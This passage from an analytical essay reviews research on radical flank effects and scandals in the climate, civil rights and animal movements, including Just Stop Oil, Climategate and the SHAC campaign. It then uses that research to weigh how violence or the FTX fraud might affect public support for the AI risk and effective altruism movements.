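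*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) added a condition in which the whole movement was violent, to test whether radicals look worse when the movement also includes peaceful activists. In this British study, 485 people read a fake newspaper article about protests against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. A group called PlanetVeg demonstrated peacefully and emailed staff and students. A smaller group, SuperGreens, was either equally peaceful or harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. Support included willingness to join a group's protests or give it money. Support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when its allies were peaceful and 4.12 when they were violent, a gain of half a standard deviation. The violent group received about as little support alongside PlanetVeg as it did in an entirely violent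 movement.

The American study reversed this pattern. Its 455 participants read about a campaign against fracking in which the radicals rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. The moderates' score rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could easily be chance, while the radicals scored 1.91 beside peaceful allies and 2.70 beside violent ones. Dasch and colleagues point out that the American article described the two groups as former colleagues who had split over tactics, while the British article gave them no such history. Readers may give moderates less credit for their restraint if they know the two groups used to be one.

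The participants' own views could also explain the difference. Nearly everyone in the British study sympathised with environmentalism (only 6.8% scored at or below the midpoint of the scale). In the American study, sympathetic participants supported the moderates significantly more when radicals were present and unsympathetic participants did not, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. A positive flank effect may therefore mostly move people from one part of a movement to another, which is less useful than winning over opponents.

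A small replication also failed to find the large British gain. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025), a student project, gave the same scenario to 127 Americans and found a difference of just 0.03 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from roughly -0.3 to 0.4. The result is therefore evidence against a gain of half a standard deviation, at least among Americans, but it is compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,600 people. Kane's sample was also less conservative than the original and had fewer women.

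The French experiment was large enough to detect a small gain but found no evidence of one. One possible reason is that moderates have to make the contrast clear themselves. *They're going too far* reports an experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults, none of them activists. A moderate climate group gained from the presence of radicals only if it distanced itself from their actions, and gained nothing if it endorsed them. Most real moderates would rather say nothing, which is different from endorsing the radicals, and the silent moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments still gained a little.

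### Just Stop Oil and Last Generation

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). The share who supported Friends of the Earth, the long-established environmental charity they used as the moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The more a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown, the more their view of Friends of the Earth tended to improve.

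The effect was tiny, though. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.02 points, but average support rose by 0.06. So even if Just Stop Oil caused the whole association, it accounts for only about a third of the increase. The UN climate summit COP27 was going on at the same time and may explain much of the rest. Awareness was not random either, since people who were following climate news more closely that fortnight would have heard more about both organisations. The researchers' best reply is that if growing awareness of Just Stop Oil merely reflected an interest in climate news, we would expect it to go with growing support for climate policy, and it didn't. The association with policy support was slightly negative, but not significantly so.

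Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) studied Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group, yet concern about climate change stayed high throughout. The group demanded an end to new oil and gas licences. Newspaper articles on licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. But when the researchers asked 250 people what the group wanted, only 17 gave a reasonably accurate answer.

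Public opinion turned against a ban on new licences that summer and later recovered. A minister had called the Labour Party, which favoured the ban, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Berglund and colleagues think Conservative voters were more likely responding to the government's arguments about energy independence than to the activists. They conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against climate policy. But the government cited the group to justify new laws against protest, which can also affect other activists.

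German evidence suggests that a real flank effect can be brief and can depend on politics. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. They used a language model, checked against human coders, to rate attitudes to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Over 30 days, coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, predicted warmer attitudes than coverage of Fridays for Future itself did, both in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets. In comments at right-leaning outlets, attitudes became colder. The benefit didn't last, and over longer periods the effect in comments at left-leaning outlets was negative. Simpson and colleagues had found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, but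 people who comment on news articles are probably more partisan than paid survey respondents.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found many positive flank effects but concluded that a negative one is more likely when radicals use violence. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which fictional radicals threw stones or injured a guard and support for the moderates rose or did not change. The review is probably the better guide on this point, because real violence has real victims and opponents who want to blame the moderates for it, and the experiments had neither.

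### Whose support changed

Many of these findings seem to conflict only because the researchers measured support for different things. The table compares four sets of experiments.

| Experiments | Support for the radicals | Support for the moderates | Support for the cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Fell | Not tested | Fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Fell | Rose by 0.14 standard deviations | No detectable change |
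| Dasch and colleagues | Fell | Rose by 0.50 in the UK, no significant change in the US | No significant change in the US |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Fell | No evidence of a gain | Fell |

Extreme tactics clearly make people dislike those who use them. Moderates gain a little or nothing, and no experiment in the table found that they lost support. Results differ on whether extreme tactics reduce support for the cause. The experiments by Joly and colleagues and by Nylund and colleagues, which are not in the table, also found no clear damage to it. The French sample was nearly five times as large as the larger of Simpson and colleagues' two samples, so it could have revealed a drop that theirs missed. Simpson and colleagues' participants had also read about a peaceful group, which may have reminded them that sensible people share the radicals' views.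 The best guess is that extreme protest damages the cause slightly, and more as the tactics get worse.

These measures don't quite cover messenger trust. Someone may refuse to march with a group, or feel they have nothing in common with its members, and still believe what the members say about the climate. A drop in support for radical AI protesters therefore wouldn't show that people had stopped believing them about AI.

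Contrast is also less likely in AI than in climate politics, because fewer people know both kinds of group. After the M25 blockade, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was well enough known that half of them supported it. Someone who hears about activists blocking OpenAI's doors may not know of a moderate group to compare them with. If she later comes across a careful research institute, the activists may be all she knows about its cause. Simpson and colleagues expect guilt by association to be more likely in this situation. People in Washington or at AI companies can make the comparison much more easily.

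### Why a fraudulent donor is not a radical flank

These results are a poor guide to whether Sam Bankman-Fried made honest AI safety groups look better by comparison, because a radical flank visibly acts for its cause. Drivers stuck behind a blockade know that the protesters are worried about the climate, even if they get the demand wrong. A fraud draws attention to the stolen money instead, and customers who lose their deposits learn nothing about AI from it. The movement therefore gets bad publicity without the publicity for its issue that might have made up for it.

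Contrast also works differently with fraud because the public can't easily see who is honest. People can't tell by looking at a charity whether its accounts are in order, and Bankman-Fried's own business looked respectable until it collapsed, so a scandal like his gives them a reason to wonder about other organisations. A blockade doesn't raise similar doubts about a peaceful group such as Friends of the Earth, because anyone can see that it isn't sitting on the motorway. People also expect honesty as a minimum, so a charity gets little credit for it, while a moderate activist may get credit for choosing a march over a riot.

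Financial ties are also harder to disown. PauseAI can truthfully say that it refused to let Stop AI's founders break the law. An organisation that accepted a grant from FTX's charitable arm can condemn the fraud and even return the money, but it still benefited from the grant. The Austrian participants rewarded moderates for rejecting the radicals' actions, but they might not have rewarded a group for rejecting a donor after spending his money.

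Bankman-Fried's fraud is unlikely to help the moderates in effective altruism, though some people may well see it as an extreme tactic for the cause because he gave money to it. He committed the fraud in secret, so there was no public debate over tactics in which the moderates could have opposed him. People who blame his philosophy are also likely to suspect others who share it. The experiments on radical flanks didn't test this, because the moderates in them had no hidden conduct for participants to worry about.

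Sexual misconduct resembles a radical flank even less. A man who harasses a colleague isn't trying to draw attention to anything, and the people he harms are often members of the movement. Other organisations might gain by comparison if they are known to handle complaints well, as Lyft gained from Uber's mistake, but ordinary contrast between institutions explains that gain without a theory of protest. Violence by people who fear AI is much closer to what these researchers studied, since the attacker usually means to serve the cause, even if no group in the movement wants his help.

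## Scandal and violence in the civil rights, environmental and animal movements

Participants in the flank experiments gave their opinions minutes after reading about a protest, but real movements have dealt with violent allies, disgraced leaders and accusations of disloyalty for years. The donations, votes and laws from those years are better evidence of lasting effects, although their causes are much harder to identify.

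### Donations to civil rights groups

Haines first measured radical flank effects by tracking the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, in a 1984 paper and a 1988 book. The organisations ranged from the National Urban League, which worked on education, jobs and housing, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical of the seven. Morgan (1990) summarises the results in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965, SNCC and another radical group, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), received less. Haines concluded that the radicals had led white donors to support the moderates.

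His figures have large gaps. Morgan points out that 46% of the income data is either estimated or missing. The moderates' income was also already rising nine years before "Black Power" became a slogan in 1966, so some of that growth must have had other causes, such as the moderates' own victories in court.

The Ford Foundation's grants are better evidence of one donor's thinking. Between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40% of its domestic programme spending, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's papers. The Urban League got by far the most, just over $4 million a year by 1970. As riots peaked in 1967 and Black Power emerged, the foundation's uneasy staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderates.

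But the foundation had already preferred moderates before then. In 1965 its programme officer Christopher Edley visited SNCC, CORE and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), and reported that none of them could lead the movement competently. The radicals therefore probably affected how much Ford gave more than who received it. The amount also depended on McGeorge Bundy, who became the foundation's president in 1966 and made racial equality a priority.

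If donors give to moderates because they fear the alternative, they should give less once the alternative fades. This is roughly what happened, though the moderates' gain lasted for years. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, summarises a 1986 study by Jenkins and Eckert, which found that funding for civil rights organisations declined after 1973, when disruption had already died down.

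The Ford Foundation was also criticised for its one grant to CORE. In 1967 it gave the Cleveland chapter $475,000, partly to register voters in Black neighbourhoods. A few months later, Carl Stokes won the mayoral election and became the first Black mayor of a major American city. Opponents accused the foundation of swinging the result, and in 1969 members of the House of Representatives questioned Bundy about the grant. Some white supremacists had already called for a boycott of Ford cars, although the foundation and the car company were separate. The foundation never gave CORE or the SCLC another grant, and by 1970 its staff had turned to funding civil rights lawsuits.

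### How white voters reacted

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) examined how Black-led protests affected the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Wasow used the Democratic vote as a rough measure of support for Black Americans' interests, because the Democrats had by then become the party of civil rights. He compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before an election with similar counties that had no protest nearby. In heavily white counties, a nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while a violent one lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

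Violence might have been more common in places where white voters were already leaving the Democrats. Wasow addressed this problem by using rainfall to predict where violence occurred after the assassination of King on 4 April 1968, when 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all within a week. Rain keeps people at home, but a wet week in April has no other obvious effect on a vote in November. Wasow estimated that the violence lowered the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no significant relationship with the vote.

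When Wasow compared the counties directly, without using rainfall, the Democrats' loss was 1.6 to 1.8 points. This smaller estimate seems safer because rain falls on whole regions at once, so one week of it provides few independent comparisons. Still, a loss of that size could decide a close election. Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April violence, moving about two points in the affected counties from Richard Nixon back to the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey. Humphrey, who lost the real election, won about 75% of the simulated ones.

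Violent and nonviolent protests drew attention to different subjects. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, a period of large nonviolent protests, and then fell almost as quickly. Concern about crime and riots, which Wasow groups together as "social control", reached about 41% in August 1967 and stayed fairly high until 1971. Ozden argues that disruptive protest makes up for being less persuasive by reaching more people. This assumes that those people are thinking about the protesters' cause, but after a riot many white voters were thinking about riots.

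Congress addressed both concerns in the Civil Rights Act of 1968, passed a week after King's death. The law banned discrimination in housing and included an anti-riot measure that conservatives had backed. A study that measured the movement's success by civil rights laws would therefore count that year as a success, even though the election results were a defeat.

These results may not apply to other periods. In Blei's Stanford Social Innovation Review article on the study, the political scientist Ryan Enos warns that racial tension in the 1960s was near its peak for the century and that the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues found the opposite effect after a violent protest in Los Angeles, where voters became more liberal on some education ballot measures. Public reaction to violence by someone who fears AI would also lack the racial hostility that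 shaped white voters' reactions in 1968.

### Armed groups alongside peaceful campaigns

Moderate civil rights groups grew richer in the same years that their political allies were losing white votes, which is a good reason not to treat income as a measure of success. Chenoweth and Schock (2017), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, also argue against this and looked instead at whether campaigns achieved their goals. They studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence.

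An armed group was fighting at the same time in 48 of these cases, and 46% of those campaigns succeeded, compared with 60% of the 58 campaigns without one. With so few cases, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Of the 29 campaigns where the armed group had grown out of the campaign itself, 41% succeeded, compared with 53% of the 19 where the two had separate origins. This is the pattern we would expect from guilt by association, but these samples are even smaller. The study's ten statistical models produced no evidence that armed groups helped.

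Armed groups may hurt a campaign mainly by reducing participation. At their peak, campaigns with an armed group had about 50,000 participants on average, against about 100,000 for those without one, after adjusting for the country's population. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed. Fewer people would plausibly march when the police expect gunfire, but low turnout could also be the cause, since activists may take up arms when they can't get enough people to march.

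A campaign for AI regulation is very different from an uprising against a dictator, so the study is more useful as a check on the popular idea that peaceful movements need a violent wing to make governments listen. Chenoweth and Schock also cite an older study by William Gamson of 53 American protest groups between 1800 and 1945. Gamson found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group was pursuing the same interests.

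### Communist ties and Martin Luther King's advisers

Opponents could also hurt the civil rights movement without any violence to point to. Stanley Levison, a New York lawyer, was one of King's closest advisers. According to Pruitt, informants had given the FBI credible reports that he was a leading financier of the Communist Party from the mid-1940s to 1956. He seems to have dropped out of party affairs around the time he met King, and The Forward's *Martin Luther King's Dangerous Friendship* notes that the government never produced evidence that he was still a member by then. Jack O'Dell, who raised funds and registered voters for the SCLC, had also been a communist.

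The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a stream of memos about two of Martin Luther King Jr.'s advisers. A government task force later concluded that these memos alarmed the attorney general and affected his decisions (report posted by The Black Vault, 2025). On 22 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy led King into the White House Rose Garden and told him to get rid of both advisers. According to The Forward, the president said his administration could not support a civil rights bill if communists tainted King's movement.

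King dismissed O'Dell. According to the King Institute's *Levison, Stanley David*, he asked for proof that Levison was a threat, and Levison himself then chose to cut off all visible ties to protect the movement's relationship with the administration. Levison continued to advise King through an intermediary. The FBI found out, and in October Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King.

The communist association mainly reduced trust in King among a few powerful people. They controlled the administration's support for the civil rights bill, so they could demand that King disavow Levison even though he had seen no proof. They kept supporting the bill, which became the Civil Rights Act in 1964. King's half-hearted disavowal may have been worse than either a real break or an open refusal, because he lost Levison's public help and also appeared to have deceived the president.

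Fear of being linked to communism also changed what the civil rights movement asked for. The Communist Party had long called for racial equality, so many anti-communists argued that anyone who supported civil rights must be a communist. According to The Nation's *Lost Causes Not Yet Found*, activists responded by playing down other causes that opponents would surely call communist, including economic ones. This kind of damage is hard to detect in polls because pollsters rarely ask about demands that a movement has decided not to make.

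Bayard Rustin, one of King's most experienced advisers, faced pressure from an ally as well as attacks from an enemy. He had belonged to the Young Communist League, and he was gay at a time when sex between men was a crime. In 1960 Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Black Democratic congressman, threatened to claim falsely that King and Rustin were lovers unless King called off protests at the Democratic convention. Rustin offered to resign, and King let him go.

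Three years later Rustin organised the March on Washington, but only with the title of deputy director, because other leaders had doubts about him. Two weeks before the march, Senator Strom Thurmond denounced him in the Senate as a communist, a draft dodger and a homosexual. This time the movement's leaders defended him, and about 250,000 people came to the march. The facts about Rustin had hardly changed since 1960, but Thurmond was a well-known segregationist, and giving in to him would have looked like surrender. Powell and the Kennedys, by contrast, had made their demands in private and had something King needed.

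### The Climategate emails

In November 2009 somebody hacked into servers at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit in Britain and put thousands of stolen emails online. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* recounts how opponents of climate science took the most damaging-sounding passages out of context and presented them as proof of a conspiracy. A few months later, critics found an unsupported prediction about Himalayan glaciers in a report by the UN's climate panel.

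Several inquiries examined the emails in 2010. A House of Commons committee, a scientific panel under Lord Oxburgh and a review under Sir Muir Russell all found no evidence that the scientists had falsified their results. However, the Russell review criticised the scientists and their university for a consistent lack of openness, particularly in handling requests for information. That lack of openness made the charge of falsification easier to believe.

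Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, compared representative surveys of Americans from 2008 and from the weeks around New Year 2010. Belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists had all fallen significantly. People worried about AI risk might fear this combined loss of concern and trust most after a scandal. However, trust fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views, and Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming.

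The emails were probably responsible for only part of the decline. More than a year passed between the surveys, during which the economy was in recession, a new president and Congress took office, news coverage of climate change shrank and the winter was unusual. Leiserowitz and colleagues consider all of these explanations. The decline was concentrated among conservatives, but that doesn't show how much the emails contributed. Conservatives may have been readier to believe the accusations, but they also had reason to turn against climate policy once Barack Obama was promoting it.

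Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who has long studied American opinion on climate change, thought the effect was small. In Big Think's *Data Show That Climategate Has Had Limited Impact on Public Perceptions*, he said the scientific community was overreacting. He suggested that some people had become more doubtful because temperatures seemed to have stopped rising. He conceded that trust could in theory have fallen sharply after his 2009 survey, so his argument relied partly on how slowly public opinion usually changes. The two views are compatible if the scandal had a real effect on a minority of Americans and a small effect on average trust.

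Interest in the scandal faded quickly. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith tracked Google searches for "global warming hoax" as a sign of public scepticism. According to the University of Oxford, these searches jumped just after news of the hack but soon returned to their earlier level. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that they were higher in the year before the two controversies than in the year after.

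Search data can't prove that trust recovered, though. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* points out that someone who looks up an alleged hoax may want evidence of wrongdoing or just an explanation of the story. Someone who decided in December 2009 that climate scientists were dishonest could also have stopped searching without changing her mind.

Lewandowsky (2014), in *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest*, compared Google data on Climategate with how often sceptical blogs mentioned it. Public interest was brief, but the bloggers' interest was still growing five years after the hack, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On While Public Demands Action* (2014). A small group can keep an old scandal ready to use in the next political fight, when most people have forgotten it and some are too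 young to have heard of it.

Maibach (2011) found that the scandal also undermined American TV meteorologists' belief in global warming, and possibly their trust in climate scientists. This matters because 56% of American adults trusted TV weather reporters as a source on global warming, compared with 36% for the mainstream news media. Viewers who had never heard of the emails could still have picked up doubts from their weather forecaster.

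### The Huntingdon campaign and the law that followed

Radical animal activists gave Congress a reason to pass a law that applied to the whole animal movement. Their main target was Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) pressured the company and "tertiary targets", the firms that did business with it. Synder recounts in the University of Oregon's McNair Research Journal that the campaign was partly a response to an undercover video by People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals that showed Huntingdon employees abusing beagles. A senior FBI official told a Senate hearing that nobody could attribute a death or serious injury to radical environmental and animal rights groups, but called them "one of the most serious domestic terrorism threats" to the country.

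Congress passed the *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006), which gave the Justice Department more power to prosecute such activists. An earlier law had covered only property, and the new one also protected people who worked in animal industries, according to Animal People's *Bush inks amended version of Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006). The Act covers threats and harassment that cause fear without physically disrupting a business, as well as action against companies that deal with an animal enterprise. The security site OODA Loop gives posting employees' home telephone numbers online as an example of conduct the Act covers. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

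The bill met almost no resistance. The Senate passed it unanimously, and only five representatives voted when it went through the House, according to the campaign group Last Chance for Animals. The Civil Liberties Defense Center's *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act (AETA)* attributes the law to lobbying by the American Legislative Exchange Council, which it describes as largely funded by corporations that profit from animals. Last Chance for Animals and the Center both opposed the Act, but the timing gives some support to their suspicion that it was not meant only to stop SHAC. A jury convicted SHAC's leading American activists under the earlier law in March 2006, eight months before President George W. Bush signed the new one.

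The Act says it doesn't prohibit constitutionally protected peaceful protest. Even so, five activists sued, saying that fear of prosecution had made them give up lawful activities. Only one of them had been a defendant in the SHAC case. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in 2014 because it considered the fear too speculative. If the activists were telling the truth, the new law had affected them without being used against them. Experiments on radical flanks would have missed this harm, because a moderate group can remain popular while its members become afraid to protest.

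Many people still supported better treatment of animals. In 2008, two years after the Act, about 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 2, which required farms to give hens, pigs and calves room to turn around. Without a comparable vote from before the SHAC campaign, we can't tell whether support had changed, but the result shows that a movement can face a harsh new law on protest and still win a large majority for one of its policies.

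### A resignation at the Humane Society

The Humane Society of the United States, a large and moderate animal charity, was a main sponsor of Proposition 2. In February 2018 its chief executive, Wayne Pacelle, resigned after women accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. The board had voted to keep him a day earlier. Several directors resigned in protest at that vote, and some donors threatened to stop giving.

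That November the charity helped win another vote in California, on Proposition 12, which set stricter rules for housing farm animals. About 63% of voters supported it, nearly the same share as had backed the earlier measure ten years before. The two proposals were different, so the scandal could have reduced support by a few points without anyone noticing. It clearly did not ruin the campaign, probably because most voters had never heard of Pacelle and the measure was about cages.

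The donors and directors were reacting both to the accusations and to the board's decision to keep the chief executive. His resignation removed the second grievance within a day. They also had more influence than an ordinary voter would. Without them, the charity might have kept him and let the scandal continue into the campaign season.

### How these movements compare with AI risk

The civil rights movement had enormous public support, including hundreds of thousands of members of the NAACP, its oldest major organisation. It could lose an adviser or a foundation grant and still draw a huge crowd to Washington. The AI risk movement is far smaller. The 2019 estimate put EA at 10,000 people at most, about 4% of the crowd at the 1963 March on Washington. The AI risk movement therefore relies more on a few relationships with officials, companies and donors, and a scandal that ends one of them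 does proportionally more harm. But the fall in turnout that Chenoweth and Schock associate with armed groups would hurt it less, because most of its influence comes from research and lobbying.

However, many people outside the movement also worry about AI. In this respect, AI regulation is somewhat like the Californian votes on farm animals. Most people who voted for larger cages did not belong to the Humane Society, and they could object to small cages without trusting its chief executive.

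Climate science is the closest match to AI risk in how much the public relies on experts. People could see that a bus was segregated without trusting Rustin, and viewers of the Huntingdon video could judge the treatment of the beagles for themselves. But most people have to take a specialist's word that carbon dioxide warms the planet or that an advanced AI system could escape human control. Climategate suggests that when people rely on experts in this way, a scandal over honesty can reduce both trust and concern, mainly among those whose politics already incline them to doubt. Climate scientists also had the advantage that investigators could compare the accusations with published data, whereas no inquiry could check an estimate of extinction risk in this way.

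Funding for AI safety is much more concentrated than it was for the civil rights groups Haines studied. Those groups received money from individuals, churches, unions, corporations, foundations and the government, so they didn't all depend on how the Ford Foundation responded to questioning in Congress. A similar hearing about a grant from Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder of AI safety, could affect the whole field. Concentration also makes the gain that Haines found less likely, because that gain depends on uncommitted donors turning to moderates out of fear of the radicals, and the largest AI safety funder already supports the moderates.

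Of the three movements, the civil rights movement faced the most powerful opponents. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) describes how Southern Democrats chaired Senate committees and could stop a bill without needing a scandal. Campaigners for AI regulation also have opponents in government, including the Trump administration officials who attacked effective altruism by name in 2026. But AI companies employ many of the people who warn about AI, whereas Huntingdon did not employ animal rights activists to improve how its laboratories treated animals. An attack on effective altruists can therefore hurt some AI companies as well as their critics, and it may help those companies' competitors.

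Violence would give the AI companies and their critics a different common interest, protecting people from attack. Congress could pass a law to protect AI executives, employees and data centres, with as little opposition as the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act met in 2006. If that law also covered harassment or economic pressure, groups such as Stop AI would be at obvious legal risk, and PauseAI's lawful protesters might need legal advice before protesting outside an office.

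## What the FTX collapse did to public opinion

Sam Bankman-Fried founded both FTX and a trading firm called Alameda Research. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a balance sheet suggesting that Alameda depended heavily on a digital token issued by FTX, and the whole business collapsed that month (Fortune, 2024). FTX had promised to keep customers' deposits safe and separate, but Bankman-Fried told colleagues to alter its code so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). He stole more than $8 billion from customers and spent it on things including investments, political donations and property. A jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit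 more than $11 billion. McGreevy (2026), in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*, reports that an appeals court upheld his conviction and sentence in June 2026 and refused him a new trial.

Sam Bankman-Fried had personal and financial ties to EA. He said he had gone into finance because of "earning to give", the EA idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating the money. He was close to William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, who had tried to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2022). Bankman-Fried also led a $580 million investment round in the AI company Anthropic, and his Future Fund had pledged $160 million to causes that included a lot of AI safety research. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, warned that if EA fell into disrepute, AI safety might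 lose talented students as well as money.

### Early surveys of students and the public

EA recruits heavily at universities, so students were an obvious group to worry about. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that often studies EA, commissioned a campus survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Most of the students had never come across EA. Of the 233 who had, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what effective altruism means or where they had first heard of it, according to *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023). Given the sample size, the true share could be from about 3% to 9%.

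The two questions probably missed some of the damage. A student who heard about EA from a friend in 2021, and went off it after the fraud, could answer both accurately without mentioning FTX. One reader of the results suggested asking people directly whether they had any concerns about EA. So the 5.6% is better evidence of how many students thought of FTX first than of how many held it against EA. Student organisers, who would have heard complaints, didn't seem very worried. In May 2023, their average concern about how other students saw their groups was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

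Rethink Priorities also surveyed the American public before and after the collapse. Awareness of EA stayed low, and about 99% of the people who knew of it did not mention FTX. Their attitudes toward EA remained positive on average and may have improved. However, people who knew of both EA and FTX rated EA about 1.5 standard deviations lower than people who knew only of EA. That gap is three times the largest gain in the radical flank experiments, but the estimate is very uncertain because so few people knew of both. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* acknowledges that opinion may have worsened among those few.

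These surveys came before Bankman-Fried's trial in the autumn of 2023, which put him back in the news for a month. The reader who suggested asking about concerns also predicted that the trial would make more people think worse of EA. Later surveys give that prediction some support.

### Who has really heard of effective altruism?

Asking people whether they have heard of EA gives a misleading answer, because many say yes to anything that sounds plausible. Rethink Priorities addressed this in Pulse, its series of large surveys on charitable causes and EA. The first wave (July to September 2024) had 4,890 respondents, and the second (February to April 2025) had about 5,600. Rethink Priorities statistically adjusted the results of both to match the American adult population.

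Respondents first picked the terms they had heard of from a list that included an invented one, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which about 8% claimed to know. The table gives the share of adults in the second wave who claimed to have heard of various names.

| Name | Claimed to have heard of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| FTX | 16% |
| Effective altruism | 12% |
| "Globally Neutral Advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
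| Longtermism | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |

Asking about an invented term shows roughly how many people will claim to know something that doesn't exist. If 8% claim to know a meaningless phrase, most of the 12% who claim to know EA may not know it either. Subtracting the 8% would leave 4%, but even that is probably too high, since "effective" and "altruism" are ordinary words that people can easily believe they have seen together. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the report on the first wave, describes a similar check with an invented person, Jim Spacer. About 2% of adults claimed to have heard of him, roughly as many as claimed to have heard of MacAskill or Nick Bostrom.

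Rethink Priorities therefore asked people who said they understood EA to explain it in their own words. In the first wave, a trained coder and a language model each graded the explanations, and the researchers re-examined any where the two disagreed. Definitions copied from the internet did not count. To count as aware of EA under the stricter standard, a respondent had to state one of its core ideas clearly, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or refer to someone associated with it. Vaguer answers could meet the looser standard. In both waves, 1% to 2% of adults met the looser standard, and about 1% or fewer met the stricter one.

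Bankman-Fried is thus much better known than EA. Even if everyone who could explain EA had also heard of him, they would be at most a tenth of the people who claimed to have heard of him. The rest may think he was a criminal, but they have no opinion of EA for this to change. Some people may also be forgetting the scandal, since the share who claimed to have heard of FTX fell from 19% to 16% between the two waves, and the share for Bankman-Fried from 22% to 20%.

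Among people who were genuinely aware of EA in 2025, 65% to 70% viewed it positively and 20% to 28% negatively, depending on how strictly awareness was judged. Those who also knew of FTX rated EA lower than those who didn't, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 by the stricter standard and 4.5 against 5.5 by the looser one. Gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, although only about 55 to 110 people, or 1% to 2% of the sample, were aware of EA.

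In the first wave, nine respondents alluded to FTX when they explained EA. All nine viewed EA negatively, and they made up more than half of everyone who did. They were perhaps 10% to 20% of the people with genuine awareness of EA, whereas only about 1% had mentioned FTX in the surveys before the trial. The earlier surveys may have used a looser definition of awareness, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the trial could well have strengthened the association between EA and FTX.

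Pulse surveyed volunteers from online panels, who may differ from other Americans in ways that adjusting for age or education can't correct. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the first wave and had an obvious interest in finding that the scandal had done little harm. Still, the strict test of awareness makes EA look obscure rather than popular, and the reports openly discuss the negative views linked to FTX.

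Both waves also came before the Trump administration's attacks on EA in September 2026. Rethink Priorities had planned a third wave for later in 2025. No published survey appears to have repeated the test of genuine awareness since the attacks, so the share who know what EA is could now be higher than 1% to 2%.

### How far the average could move

Since only people who know of both a scandal and a movement can connect them, the effect on an audience's average opinion of the movement is roughly:

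average change = share who know the movement × share of those who also know of the scandal × drop in rating among people who know of both

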